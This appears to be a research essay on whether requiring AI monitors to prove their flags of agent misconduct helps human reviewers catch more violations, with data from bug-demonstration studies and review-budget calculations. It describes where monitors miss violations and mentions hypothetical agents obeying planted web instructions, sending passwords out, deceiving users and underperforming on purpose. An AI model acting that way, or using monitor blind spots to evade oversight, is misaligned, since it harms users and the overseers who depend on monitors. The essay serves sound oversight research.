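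A harmful omission leaves no offending passage to quote. An AI system that writes up medical consultations, for example, may leave out an allergy the patient mentioned. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice such gaps. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which the two notes differed by a single error. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. An earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages found that physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A human reviewer might therefore notice an omission that an AI monitor would miss.

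Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation, then check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. But every flag from the first method named the missing fact, which gives a reviewer something specific to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that placeholders at the gaps also help models detect missing text, but in real use the locations of the gaps are unknown.

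Some violations can no longer be demonstrated because the agent's environment has changed. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page, and the page's owner deletes the instruction an hour later. Rerunning the agent on the page will show nothing wrong. Rerunning it on a saved copy might demonstrate the violation, though the agent could still act differently the second time.

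### Mild requirements can raise recall

Requiring evidence short of a demonstration doesn't necessarily reduce recall. The other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that using evidence better can even help a monitor find more. They studied monitors that look for coding agents' decisions that a user would want to verify. Many of these decisions are reasonable choices that the user did not know about, so the results apply only partly to dangerous behaviour.

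The researchers compared monitors that read raw code or session logs with monitors that read the same material after a program had organised it. The program splits the material into small pieces and records where each came from. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity, such as a user's request, the agent's action and the response. It then links related activities and arranges them for the monitor to compare with the task. It builds these links using fixed rules and no language model. The monitor still decides whether something needs the user's attention.

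They used three benchmarks. In the first, they removed requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to notice software behaviour that the document no longer specified. The second contained the silent code changes. The third came from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. They hid the objection from the monitor.

For each benchmark, Sun and colleagues selected 50 samples that warranted telling the user about a decision and 50 that did not. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, judged every sample twice, once from the raw material and once from the organised evidence. With the organised evidence, recall, counted when a model raised a flag, rose in all nine comparisons, and the false-positive rate fell in eight. For Luna on the silent code changes, the false-positive rate rose from 52% to 58%. The results below are averaged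 over the three models.

| Benchmark | Recall, raw → organised | False-positive rate, raw → organised |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 70% → 80% | 25% → 19% |
| Silent code changes | 81% → 83% | 38% → 31% |
| Real sessions | 62% → 69% | 55% → 43% |

The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but limited. Two of the nine gains in recall were each just one extra sample out of 50, and the comparisons are not independent because all three models judged the same samples. Both versions of each monitor also had to explain their decisions, so the experiment tested a better way to supply evidence to a monitor, not a rule that blocks flags that lack evidence.

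Such a rule could still stop monitors from escalating real problems. In a separate test on the real sessions, monitors had to cite one or two pieces of evidence for the decision they identified. Even the best monitor cited a piece from the reference answer in only 61% of sessions. Other evidence may sometimes have been valid too, but a rule that accepted only the reference evidence would have blocked many true flags.

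Requiring a reason can also help, provided the monitor writes it before the verdict. Mahmud originally asked for the verdict first. He saw the largest improvement when he reversed the order and told the models to trace the circuit's logic step by step. Accuracy rose from 70% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 72% to 84% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 79% to 90% for Gemma 4.

To find out why, he tested the two changes separately on these three models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. Asking a model for step-by-step tracing after it had already committed to a verdict tripled the length of its answers but did not improve accuracy. In 15 answers from the original test, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. With the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

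Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. GPT-4.1's false-positive rate fell from 59% to 19%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. That share also rose for GPT-4.1 mini, from 2.6% to 14.0%, and for Llama, from 26.3% to 36.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, improved slightly on both measures. A company should therefore test the change on its own monitor, since a weaker model may flag fewer of the real bugs.

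Having the monitor give its reason before its verdict could still raise recall after human review when there are more flags than reviewers can check. Suppose a monitor with GPT-4.1's error rates reads 10,000 sessions a day, ten of them violations, and reviewers check 50 flags at random. They would find about 0.08 violations a day if the monitor gives its verdict first and 0.24 if it gives its reason first. Both rates are very low, but the reason-first rate is nearly three times as high, even though the monitor itself misses more violations in that order.

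### What a failing test leaves open

A demonstration can show what a program does without showing that the behaviour is wrong. This is a problem when nobody has fully written down the correct behaviour. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write tests for proposed code changes. The system looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. The researchers call each such failure a *weak catch*. Unless the test is faulty, a weak catch proves that the program's behaviour has changed. It is a *strong catch* only if the change in behaviour was unwanted.

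One version of the system treats the proposed change as though it were a bug and writes tests that distinguish the new code from the old. Another infers what the programmer was trying to do and what could go wrong. It then adds those mistakes to copies of the old code, writes tests that detect them and runs the tests on the proposed change. The second version produced a weak catch for 7.9% of code changes, compared with 4.0% for the first.

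Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers about promising weak catches. Eight of the catches turned out to be real problems, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 are a reason not to treat a failing test as proof of a bug, especially since people had already chosen which failures were worth asking about. Language models and fixed rules helped sort the failures, which cut human review work by about 70%. The researchers believe this sorting lost no strong catches, but they did not establish it.

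They described the change in behaviour to the engineer and asked whether it was expected, rather than sending a test to debug. This kept false alarms quick to handle, since engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. A value that changes from true to false is especially easy to judge, while a new order of items in a large data structure takes far longer. In the formula for the value of a review, a simpler question lowers *V*, the effort a check takes, so less certain flags become worth sending.

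AI agents raise the same question of what was expected. In the billing case, an isolated run may prove that the script sends the dummy passwords to an outside address. But the address could belong to a password-management service the company has hired, so someone still has to check whether the transfer was authorised.

A written specification makes that judgement easier, but a test can still be wrong. Mahmud started with 120 modules presumed buggy because they had failed a test. On inspection, six had no logical fault and had failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the 12 models had apparently missed. Such mistakes can happen without anyone fabricating proof, so a reviewer should ask what a test measures even when it gives the same result every time.

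### Giving each kind of violation its own standard

A single standard of proof for all flags would be too strict for some violations or too lax for others. To set separate standards, a company can first divide each kind of violation into what happened, which rule it broke and why the agent did it. In the billing case, the monitor can show that passwords leave the machine and quote the task instructions, which don't mention sending them anywhere. It shouldn't have to prove that the agent meant to steal them, because the company needs to stop the transfer either way.

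The company should next test the strictest plausible standard on violations it has already confirmed or planted. A skilled engineer should get the same records and tools as the monitor and try to produce the evidence the standard requires. If the engineer usually can't, the company should choose a milder standard. Even if the engineer can, the monitor may still fail, so before enforcing the standard, the company also needs to measure how often the monitor produces the evidence.

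The company can then choose the strictest standard that excludes few true flags. It should accept weaker evidence when a missed violation would be very harmful, because the break-even probability is then lower. The rule also needs to describe the evidence precisely. A monitor told to "quote the problem" can't quote an allergy that is missing from a note, but it can quote the patient mentioning the allergy and report that it searched the note without finding it. A reasonable first set of standards might look like this.

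| Kind of violation | Evidence to require | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in code | A failing test and the requirement it contradicts | Whether the test is sound and the behaviour unwanted |
| Harmful intent | Log lines that show the act | The motive, if the response depends on it |
| Deception | The misleading statement and the record that contradicts it | Whether the agent knew, and what it was trying to achieve |
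| Deliberate underperformance | Results under different instructions, or reasoning that shows a plan to hold back | Whether the gap has an innocent cause |
| Harmful omission | The passage that establishes the missing fact, and the result of a search for it | Whether the fact matters or appears in other words |
| Event in an environment that no longer exists | Log entries or a saved copy of what the agent saw | Whether the record is complete enough |

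The company should set these categories in advance and check which one each flag belongs to. Otherwise, a monitor that fails to demonstrate a code flaw could describe it as harmful intent and escalate it with only a few quoted log lines as proof.

The standards can become stricter as record-keeping improves. If the company starts saving the web pages its agents read and the state of their machines before risky actions, it may be able to replay events it could previously only read about in a log. The company should repeat the engineer's trial before asking the monitor for that stronger evidence.

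## Measuring how many true flags cannot be proved

The engineer's trial shows which violations a person can demonstrate, but the monitor may fail to demonstrate many of them. Before a company enforces an evidence requirement, it should estimate how often the monitor can prove a true flag (*d*) and how often a false flag gets through with a bad proof (*e*). If *d* is 60%, the rule blocks 40% of the true flags.

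To measure either rate, the company needs cases whose answers it already knows. The result can vary considerably with how the company collects those cases and how it handles cases nobody can settle. Several research teams have run into these problems while testing systems that look for software bugs.

### A test on 192 bug reports

*ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its system, AnyPoC, uses several AI agents to turn a written bug report into a working demonstration or reject it. An analyser reads the code and rejects reports that misdescribe it. A generator then writes a demonstration, runs it and saves the output, or gives up. A checker that can't see the generator's reasoning reruns the demonstration in a fresh environment, then decides whether the output shows the bug and whether a real user could cause it.

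The researchers collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and SQLite. An AI bug finder had written half the reports in each group, and people had filed the other half in the projects' bug trackers. The researchers tested two versions of AnyPoC, one running on Claude Opus 4.5 and the other on GPT-5.2-Codex, and checked every resulting demonstration by hand.

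| Reports | Outcome counted | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 true, AI-written | Valid demonstration | 38 | 35 |
| 48 true, human-filed | Valid demonstration | 24 | 26 |
| 48 false, AI-written | Demonstration wrongly accepted | 6 | 3 |
| 48 false, human-filed | Demonstration wrongly accepted | 8 | 1 |

The Opus version gave valid demonstrations for 62 of the 96 true reports (65%) and the Codex version for 61 (64%). The Opus version rejected 82 of the 96 false reports and the Codex version rejected 92, so *e* was 15% and 4% respectively. These are good results for a hard task, and the same models working as ordinary coding agents claimed to have demonstrated most of the false reports. But requiring a valid demonstration from either version would have blocked more than a third of the real bugs.

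AnyPoC's own checker also accepted demonstrations that the researchers judged invalid, for six true reports in the Opus version and two in the Codex version. Counting those reports raises *d* to 71% for Opus and 66% for Codex. A company could reasonably count them, since the flags do reach a reviewer, but the evidence doesn't show the bug, so the reviewer may dismiss a real problem. It is safer to report *d* both with and without them.

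### Why the rate may be closer to half

The totals hide a large difference between AI-written and human-filed true reports. The Opus version demonstrated 79% of the AI-written ones but only 50% of the human-filed ones, and the Codex version demonstrated 73% and 54%.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the AI-written reports. Their bug finder had produced 1,214 reports on the seven programs, and they had run AnyPoC on each one to validate it. The test includes all 48 that turned out to be true. Zhao and colleagues don't describe any separate search for true reports among those AnyPoC had rejected, so the 48 are most likely bugs that AnyPoC had already demonstrated once. If so, the 79% mainly measures how often AnyPoC can repeat a success, and the test leaves out real bugs that it failed to demonstrate the first time.

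The human-filed reports don't have this problem, because their confirmation did not depend on AnyPoC, but they may describe a different kind of bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,444 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 software projects with the bugs that AI agents reported in the same code. About 21% of the maintainers' bugs appeared only in a particular environment, under particular timing or load, or when a person looked at the output, compared with 10% of the agents' bugs. Such bugs are harder to demonstrate automatically, so human-filed reports could have a lower *d* even without selection by AnyPoC.

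Like the AI-written reports, a monitor's flags are picked out by an AI system. But *d* has to cover all the monitor's true flags, including those that no prover has demonstrated. A company with no data of its own should therefore start from about 50% for flaws in code and treat 79% as optimistic.

The same selection affects *e*, because Zhao and colleagues drew the 48 false AI-written reports from ones AnyPoC had already rejected. That should make them easy to reject again, but the Opus version accepted a demonstration for six of them.

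They drew those rejections at random and confirmed by hand that the reports were false. This gives only limited reassurance about missed bugs. Even if all 48 rejections in the first draw were false reports, up to about 6% of all rejections could be real bugs, since at that rate a draw of 48 would contain no real bugs about one time in twenty. If AnyPoC had rejected 1,100 of the 1,214 reports, 6% would be 66 missed bugs, more than the 48 bugs it helped to find.

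### Where AnyPoC lost true reports

A company can respond to a low demonstration rate more effectively if it knows where in the process the true flags fail. Zhao and colleagues give this breakdown only for false reports. On average, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections, the generator 21% and the checker 7%. The Codex version relied on the analyser much more than the Opus version did. The published figures imply that the analyser made at least 79 of the Codex version's 92 correct rejections and at most 46 of the Opus version's 82.

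They say only that this aggressive early rejection led the Codex version to discard more true reports. It rejected 33, and the Opus version rejected 28. An analyser that rejects a report after only reading the code avoids the work of attempting a demonstration, but the system then never tests some real bugs.

The analyser was probably not the main problem in the Opus version. When the researchers reran that version on the 96 true reports without an analyser, it produced 65 valid demonstrations, only three more than before. The generator apparently could not have demonstrated most of the true reports that the analyser had rejected.

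In that rerun, the generator could consult notes that another agent had extracted from earlier attempts on the same software, covering tasks such as building it or starting its debugging tools. Without the notes, the system had demonstrated 56 bugs, and the rerun demonstrated 53 of them again. Together, the two runs demonstrated 68 of the 96 bugs, leaving 28 without a valid demonstration. A second attempt can therefore recover some true flags, and better knowledge of the environment also helps.

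AnyPoC's results also combine two kinds of failure. The generator gives up if it judges that the report is wrong or that a demonstration is impossible in its environment, and the system discards the report in both cases. A reviewer would want to treat these cases differently, because finding strong evidence against a suspicion is useful, but failing to install the right software provides almost no evidence about whether the suspicion is correct.

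### The acceptance rule changes the result

The demonstration rate also depends on how demonstrations are graded. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of grading demonstrations of known software flaws. The most lenient accepted any demonstration that made the faulty version fail. A stricter rule also required the repaired version to run cleanly. In the third, an AI judge read the output from the faulty, repaired and latest versions and decided whether the failure matched the flaw in question.

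In one run, an agent had genuinely succeeded in 106 cases.

| Grader | Real successes recognised | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | 106 | 10 |
| Strict rule | 50 | 2 |
| AI judge | 99 | 3 |

The strict rule missed more than half of the real successes because it counted anything other than a clean run as a failure. Sometimes the repaired version ended with a harmless error code or stopped for an unrelated technical reason. In other cases, the demonstration still triggered a closely related fault after the original repair. Across all the runs in the study, the strict rule discarded 204 of 464 successes, while the AI judge missed 13.

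The judge's results may be slightly inflated because the labels were not fully independent of the judge. Lee and colleagues corrected its mistakes in the same manual review that determined which successes were genuine. Still, small labelling errors could hardly explain a difference between 50 and 99.

Suppose a monitor can produce a genuine demonstration for 60% of its true flags. A strict rule that recognised 50 in 106 genuine demonstrations would reduce *d* to 28%, while the AI judge's rate would give 56%. A company that saw only the 28% might try to improve a monitor that already worked well, when it should have changed the acceptance rule. The comparison can't be used to estimate *e*, because every case in the benchmark contained a real flaw.

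How many written explanations count as correct also depends on what they have to match. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models short Python functions, some correct and some with a known bug, and asked whether each function met its description. When a model correctly rejected a buggy function, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known bug. The explanation described the right symptom, such as a wrong result, in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of functions. It named the right type of bug in 38–75%. Most of the models were fairly old, so current ones may do better.

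Some of these mismatches would matter little to an engineer. One function was supposed to count the digits in a number but stopped looping when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to the faulty condition and correctly explained that the loop stopped too early. The grader marked the bug type as wrong because the model had described the bug as missing logic, while it was officially labeled as a wrong value. Mahmud asked about the defect itself and not its category, which may help explain why he found that 94% of correct verdicts on circuit designs identified the real defect.

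Other mismatches could send an engineer to the wrong place. Explanations matched the official type for 81% of bugs involving missing logic, but for less than half of those involving unnecessary logic or a wrong operator. A rule that required the monitor to name the correct bug type would block many flags that were right that a fault existed and right about its effect. For GPT-4o on one set of functions, 59% of the correct rejections would pass that rule, while 98% would pass a rule that required only the correct symptom. The company should therefore write down what the evidence must establish before it measures anything.

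### What other filters cost in recall

Requiring a monitor to run code sometimes blocks few true flags. Jin and Chen also had each model propose a repair for any function it rejected, then ran the original and repaired functions on a set of tests. If the original passed, they normally overturned the rejection. On the three sets of functions, the average false-positive rate fell from 55% to 16%, from 69% to 29% and from 51% to 24%. The average share of bugs missed rose by at most two percentage points.

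That is close to the best result one could hope for, but the filter had an unusual advantage. It used the benchmark's own reference tests, which already distinguished most of the correct functions from the buggy ones. A monitor of AI agents rarely has a ready-made test for the violation it suspects. Still, the experiment shows that true flags can pass a strict check when good tests exist, so writing tests for common violations in advance may be a practical way to raise *d*.

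Filtering without such tests can do more harm. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines warnings from a bug-scanning program at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Staff there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and most are false. The researchers tested AI filters on 433 warnings, of which 105 pointed to real bugs.

The most accurate method combined a language model with an analysis of whether the program could reach the suspected fault. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false warnings but kept only 75–88% of the 105 real bugs, losing between 13 and 26. These figures show how much recall a system can lose when it dismisses warnings that it can't support by reasoning alone. They are not values of *d*, because the filter did not run the code or produce demonstrations.

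A less strict filter lost fewer bugs but saved much less work. Claude Opus 4, asked to reason step by step without the extra analysis, kept 94% of the real bugs and removed 25% of the false warnings. Du and colleagues note that companies usually value recall over precision, so overall accuracy alone doesn't settle which of the two filters is the better choice.

The loss in ordinary use could be larger. Du and colleagues left out warnings that remained uncertain after Tencent's reviewers examined them, as well as warnings whose surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. These exclusions are reasonable for a fair comparison between models, but a deployed filter would have to handle such warnings too, and they would probably be harder than average to classify.

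### How inconclusive cases hide the loss

Leaving out inconclusive cases can make a prover look much better than it is. Suppose a monitor tries to prove 100 true flags. It demonstrates 60, wrongly rejects 10 and reaches no conclusion on 30. It succeeds in 60 of the 70 cases it decides, or 86%. But the evidence requirement blocks all 40 flags that lack a demonstration, so *d* is 60%.

PROBE contains a real example of this kind of counting. Paina and colleagues took 100 bug reports from each of nine AI models and had a panel of models check them. Each judge had to try to demonstrate the bug. The panel confirmed 731 of the 900 reports, rejected 130 and was inconclusive on 39. The published validity rate of 85% excludes the 39 inconclusive reports. With them included, the rate is 81%.

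The difference is small because the panel reached a verdict on nearly every report. But one of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts and could not decide 43 of them.

| Researcher's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Not a bug | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 |

The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 reports that both had decided. That figure leaves out 49 reports, more than a quarter of the total, and obscures weaker agreement on false reports. The researcher judged 34 reports to be wrong, and the panel agreed on only nine of them, which would make *e* 26%.

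The unsure reports make that estimate very uncertain. If the 35 of them that the panel confirmed were real and the other eight were false, *e* would be 21%. If the reverse were true, it would be 64%. The estimate of *d* changes less. The panel confirmed all 103 bugs that the researcher considered real, which puts *d* at 100%, and the least favourable reading of the unsure reports lowers it to 93%.

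Anyone who finds that a model can prove 100% of true flags should be suspicious of the result, because some bugs are hard both for a model to demonstrate and for a human to recognise. If the human labels only the easier cases, the test will contain few of the true flags that an evidence requirement is most likely to block. The company should keep the cases the human could not settle in its results and calculate each rate under the most and least favourable assumptions about them.

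### Estimating *d* and *e* before launch

A company can collect true flags from confirmed incidents and from violations it plants itself. Only cases that score above the monitor's threshold belong in the test. A planted violation that scores below the threshold lowers recall at the flag but does not affect *d*. Similarly, false flags should come from harmless sessions that the monitor flagged. Ordinary harmless sessions would probably make *e* look too low, because they contain little that a monitor could mistake for proof.

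People should label the cases without seeing the monitor's evidence or knowing whether it found any. Otherwise, a reviewer may accept a flag as true because it came with a demonstration, and the test will repeat the selection problem in AnyPoC's AI-written reports. The company knows which violations it planted, but it should still confirm that each one took place.

At least two people should label each case, since even careful labels contain errors. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the maintainer-fixed bugs in their benchmark, a human rejected 12 and an AI agent rejected 17, but only six bugs were on both lists. If 12 of 100 flags labeled true were false and the monitor correctly failed to prove them, a real *d* of 60% would be measured as 53%.

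The monitor should then try to prove every flag with the same tools, permissions, time limit and number of attempts it will have in use. It must not know which flags are true. For each flag, the company should record whether the monitor produced a demonstration, found evidence against the suspicion, tried without success or could not try. The company should apply its usual acceptance rule to decide which demonstrations count. A person should then check whether each accepted demonstration shows the suspected violation.

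The company should report the results separately for each kind of violation. In this invented example, it has tested 120 true flags and 300 false ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much chance alone could plausibly have changed each result.

| Kind of violation | True flags proved | *d* | False flags wrongly accepted | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in code | 42 of 60 | 70% (57–80%) | 6 of 150 | 4% (2–8%) |
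| Data sent without permission | 16 of 40 | 40% (26–55%) | 2 of 100 | 2% (1–7%) |
| Misleading report to the user | 2 of 20 | 10% (3–30%) | 0 of 50 | 0% (0–7%) |
| All | 60 of 120 | 50% (41–59%) | 8 of 300 | 3% (1–5%) |

The overall *d* of 50% describes none of the three kinds well, and it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If half of the true flags in live use were misleading reports, 30% were unauthorised transfers and 20% were code flaws, the overall *d* would be only 31%. A company that planted mostly code flaws because they were easy to create would seriously underestimate how much the rule blocks.

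The intervals come from the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. With *x* successes in *n* cases, let *p* = *x*/*n*. For 95% confidence, *z* = 1.96, and the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Opus version of AnyPoC demonstrated 24 of the 48 human-filed bugs, so *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 48. The middle of the interval is (0.5 + 0.040)/1.080, or 0.5. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.00521 + 0.00042)/1.080, or 0.136, so the interval runs from 36% to 64%. The slightly more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which Paina and colleagues used, gives 35% to 65%. AnyPoC's own selection did not inflate this figure, but even so, the rule could plausibly block anywhere from little more than a third to nearly two thirds of true reports.

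To bring the margin of error down to about ten percentage points either way, a company needs nearly 100 true flags of each kind. Running the monitor five times on each of 20 flags is not a substitute for having 100 flags, because the five results for one flag are likely to be similar. Planting 100 violations made from the same template also provides less information than 100 independent cases.

Measuring the false-proof rate usually takes more cases, because the rate is small and false flags often far outnumber true ones in live use. The Codex version of AnyPoC wrongly accepted a demonstration for one of the 48 false reports that humans had filed, a rate of 2%, though by the more cautious method it could be as high as 11%. If a company sees no wrongly accepted proofs, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of false flags tested, so it would need to test about 300 false flags to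 show that *e* is probably below 1%. False flags are easy to find, since most monitors produce them every day.

If a company has too few confirmed incidents to measure rare but serious violations precisely, it should report the wide interval rather than combine those cases with easier ones to narrow it. It needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor's model or tools, or the acceptance rule. Sampling the blocked flags after launch can show whether the original estimates still hold.

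### How far bug-finding results apply to agents

The results apply best when an agent leaves a flaw in code. If the agent weakens a security check or silently changes how a program scores answers, the altered program is still there to test, much like the programs in the AnyPoC experiment. A demonstration rate of about half is a sensible first guess for these cases. The rate could be lower if the monitor lacks a working copy of the software, which Zhao and colleagues supplied for every program.

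Proving that an agent did something unauthorised is often harder than proving that code has a bug. A bug report usually names a suspected fault and its consequences, while a flag may identify only a suspicious session. In the billing case, the monitor can rerun the build script because the agent left it behind. If the agent had sent the passwords directly from its session, the monitor would have to reconstruct the session instead. The demonstration rate is probably lower for unauthorised acts than for bugs, but the difference can't be estimated from bug-finding experiments alone.

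The false-proof rate could also be higher. A bug demonstration runs the same program the report describes, so a failure is direct evidence about that program. A reconstructed session shows what the agent does now, in conditions the monitor set up. The agent might send out dummy passwords in the reconstruction even though it never sent the real ones. A checker would have to compare the reconstruction with the original log before accepting it, and none of the bug-finding tests measured how reliably a checker can do that.

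For harmful intent and deception, the company may ask for quoted evidence instead of a demonstration, and it should measure *d* against that milder standard. The closest figure so far comes from the experiments by Sun and colleagues on real coding sessions, where the best monitor cited a piece of the reference evidence 61% of the time. Many of the decisions in those sessions were harmless, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a monitor could support a true flag about misconduct.

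## Calculating whether the rule catches more violations or fewer

An evidence requirement only removes flags, so it can't make the monitor itself catch anything new. Reviewers may still find more violations under the rule, because they spend less time on false flags. This depends mainly on the number of flags, how many of them the company can review, and the rates *d* and *e*.

### Three cases

Suppose the monitor flags a share *t* of violations and a share *f* of harmless cases. Under the rule, reviewers see a violation only if the monitor flags and proves it, which happens for a share *t* × *d* of violations. They see a harmless case only if the monitor flags it and a checker accepts a bad proof, which happens for a share *f* × *e* of harmless cases.

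In the running example, *t* is 90% and *f* is 3%. If *d* = 0.65 and *e* = 0.05, which are close to the rates measured for AnyPoC, the share of violations that reach the reviewers' queue falls from 90% to 58.5%, and the share of harmless sessions that reach it falls from 3% to 0.15%.

Let *F* now stand for the number of flags before the rule and *T* for the number of those that are true. The number left after the rule is

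*F′* = *dT* + *e*(*F* − *T*).

The company can review *B* flags. For now, assume that reviewers pick flags at random and recognise every violation they see. If they can read every flag in the queue, they find every violation in it. Otherwise, they find a share of the violations equal to *B* divided by the number of flags in the queue.

| Reviews available | Found without the rule | Found with the rule | The rule helps when |
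|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all flags (*B* ≥ *F*) | *T* | *dT* | Never |
| Enough only after the rule (*F′* ≤ *B* < *F*) | *TB*/*F* | *dT* | *d* > *B*/*F* |
| Too few even after the rule (*B* < *F′*) | *TB*/*F* | *dTB*/*F′* | *d* > *e* |

If reviewers could already read every flag, the rule only discards the true flags that the monitor can't prove, and recall is multiplied by *d*. If the rule shortens the queue enough for reviewers to finish it, they catch the provable share *d* of the true flags instead of a random share *B*/*F*.

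The rule helps when *d*/*F′* is greater than 1/*F*, which means *F′* is less than *dF*. Substituting the expression for *F′* gives *dT* + *e*(*F* − *T*) < *dF*. Subtracting *dT* from both sides leaves *e*(*F* − *T*) < *d*(*F* − *T*), so *e* must be less than *d*. When reviewers are this short of time, even if the rule blocks most true flags, it helps as long as they pass more often than false ones.

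A rule that requires proof can fail to filter out false reports. When Zhao and colleagues gave their 192 bug reports to Claude Code without AnyPoC's separate checks, it offered a demonstration for 94 of the 96 true reports and 92 of the 96 false ones. A company that accepted all of these demonstrations would pay about $2.42 a report and still have 186 of the 192 reports in its queue.

### The running example under the rule

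With *d* = 0.65 and *e* = 0.05, the rule keeps 5.85 of the nine true flags and 15 of the 300 false ones on an average day. Reviewers can read all of these, about 21 flags, and have 29 of their 50 reviews left.

| What the reviewers read | Reviews used | Violations found per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flags at random | 50 | 1.5 |
| The 50 highest scores | 50 | 5 |
| Proved flags, if *d* = 0.5 | 20 | 4.5 |
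| Proved flags, if *d* = 0.65 | 21 | 5.85 |
| All 309 flags | 309 | 9 |

The rule finds four times as many violations as random review. That advantage shrinks as the company adds reviewers and disappears when *B*/*F* reaches 0.65, at about 201 reviews a day. With 250 reviews a day, random review would find 7.3 violations and the rule would still find 5.85.

The rule also makes each review more productive. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study AI-written solutions to hard problems, where experts must find a few correct solutions among many wrong ones. They derive the number of reviews needed for each correct solution that survives a filter. With true flags in place of correct solutions, and *p* for the precision of the original flags, their formula becomes

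1 + (1 − *p*)*e* / (*pd*).

In the running example, *p* is 9/309 and the result is 3.6 reviews per violation found, down from 34 without the rule. This figure is a poor guide by itself because it leaves out the violations that the rule discards. A filter that kept one true flag and no false ones would require only one review per violation found, but it would miss the other eight violations.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) has a worked example in which precision is similarly flattering. A simple scorer looks for telltale phrases to decide whether a simulated attack on an AI system succeeded, and an AI judge then checks the attempts it flags. The calculation multiplies the two sets of rates, as above. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed. The scorer flags 330 attempts, including 45 of the successes, and the judge cuts these to about 67, including 38 of the successes.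 Precision rises from 14% to 57%. The judge would greatly help a team with time for only 60 reviews, but it would cause a team that could have read all 330 flags to miss seven successful attacks.

### Comparing the rule with a higher threshold

Random review is a weak baseline for judging an evidence requirement, because the company can already use the monitor's scores to choose which flags to read. Raising the score threshold costs nothing, needs no isolated machine and can start the same day. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to a review budget, choosing only among thresholds whose expected number of reviews fits the budget. An evidence requirement should have to beat the best threshold that fits the same number of reviews.

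In the running example, reading the 50 highest scores finds five of the nine flagged violations. The rule catches more only if the monitor proves more than five of the nine, so *d* must exceed 56%. When *d* is 65%, the rule catches 0.85 more violations a day than the higher threshold, and when *d* is 50%, it catches 0.5 fewer.

AnyPoC's Opus version was above this line across all true reports but below it on the human-filed ones. A company that starts from the safer figure of 50% should expect to do slightly worse with the rule than with a higher threshold.

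It also takes fewer extra reviews to match the rule when reviewers read flags in order of score instead of at random. If the four violations outside the top 50 are spread evenly among the other 259 flags, reviewers find as many violations as the rule does by reading about the top 105 flags a day, compared with 201 at random. The number is lower still if those four violations tend to have the higher scores among the 259.

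This comparison assumes that the scores can separate the flags. If all 309 flags had the same top score, reviewers could only choose at random, and the rule would find three times as many violations as the reviewers, even with *d* = 0.5. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested often had no usable threshold at small budgets, so some companies will have this problem. Fixing the scores may cost them less than building a system for proving flags.

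The worst choice is to raise the threshold and require evidence without adjusting either. Suppose the company has already raised its threshold so that only 50 sessions a day exceed it, and then adds the evidence requirement. Reviewers could already read all 50 flags, so the requirement can only reduce the number of violations they find. At *d* = 0.65, that number falls from 5 to 3.25. To benefit from the requirement, the company has to lower the threshold again and let the monitor attempt proofs for all 309 flags.

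It could lower the threshold further to fill the 29 spare reviews. With *e* at 0.05, the reviewers could handle the false proofs from about 870 false flags a day. But only one violation is still below the threshold, so even flagging all ten would give the reviewers at most 6.5 violations. Once the queue is short enough, improving *d* helps far more than lowering the threshold.

Economists have found a related problem, which is that adding a second test can worsen selection when places are limited. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives the example of a government that can treat 5% of a population and wants to choose the people at highest risk. Risk runs from 0 to 1, and a simple test measures it with an error of up to 0.25. The government can treat the top 5% on that test, or it can send the top 10% to a second test, with an error of up to 0.20, and treat those who score in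 the top half on it. The second procedure costs more and adds a more accurate test, but the people it selects have a lower average risk.

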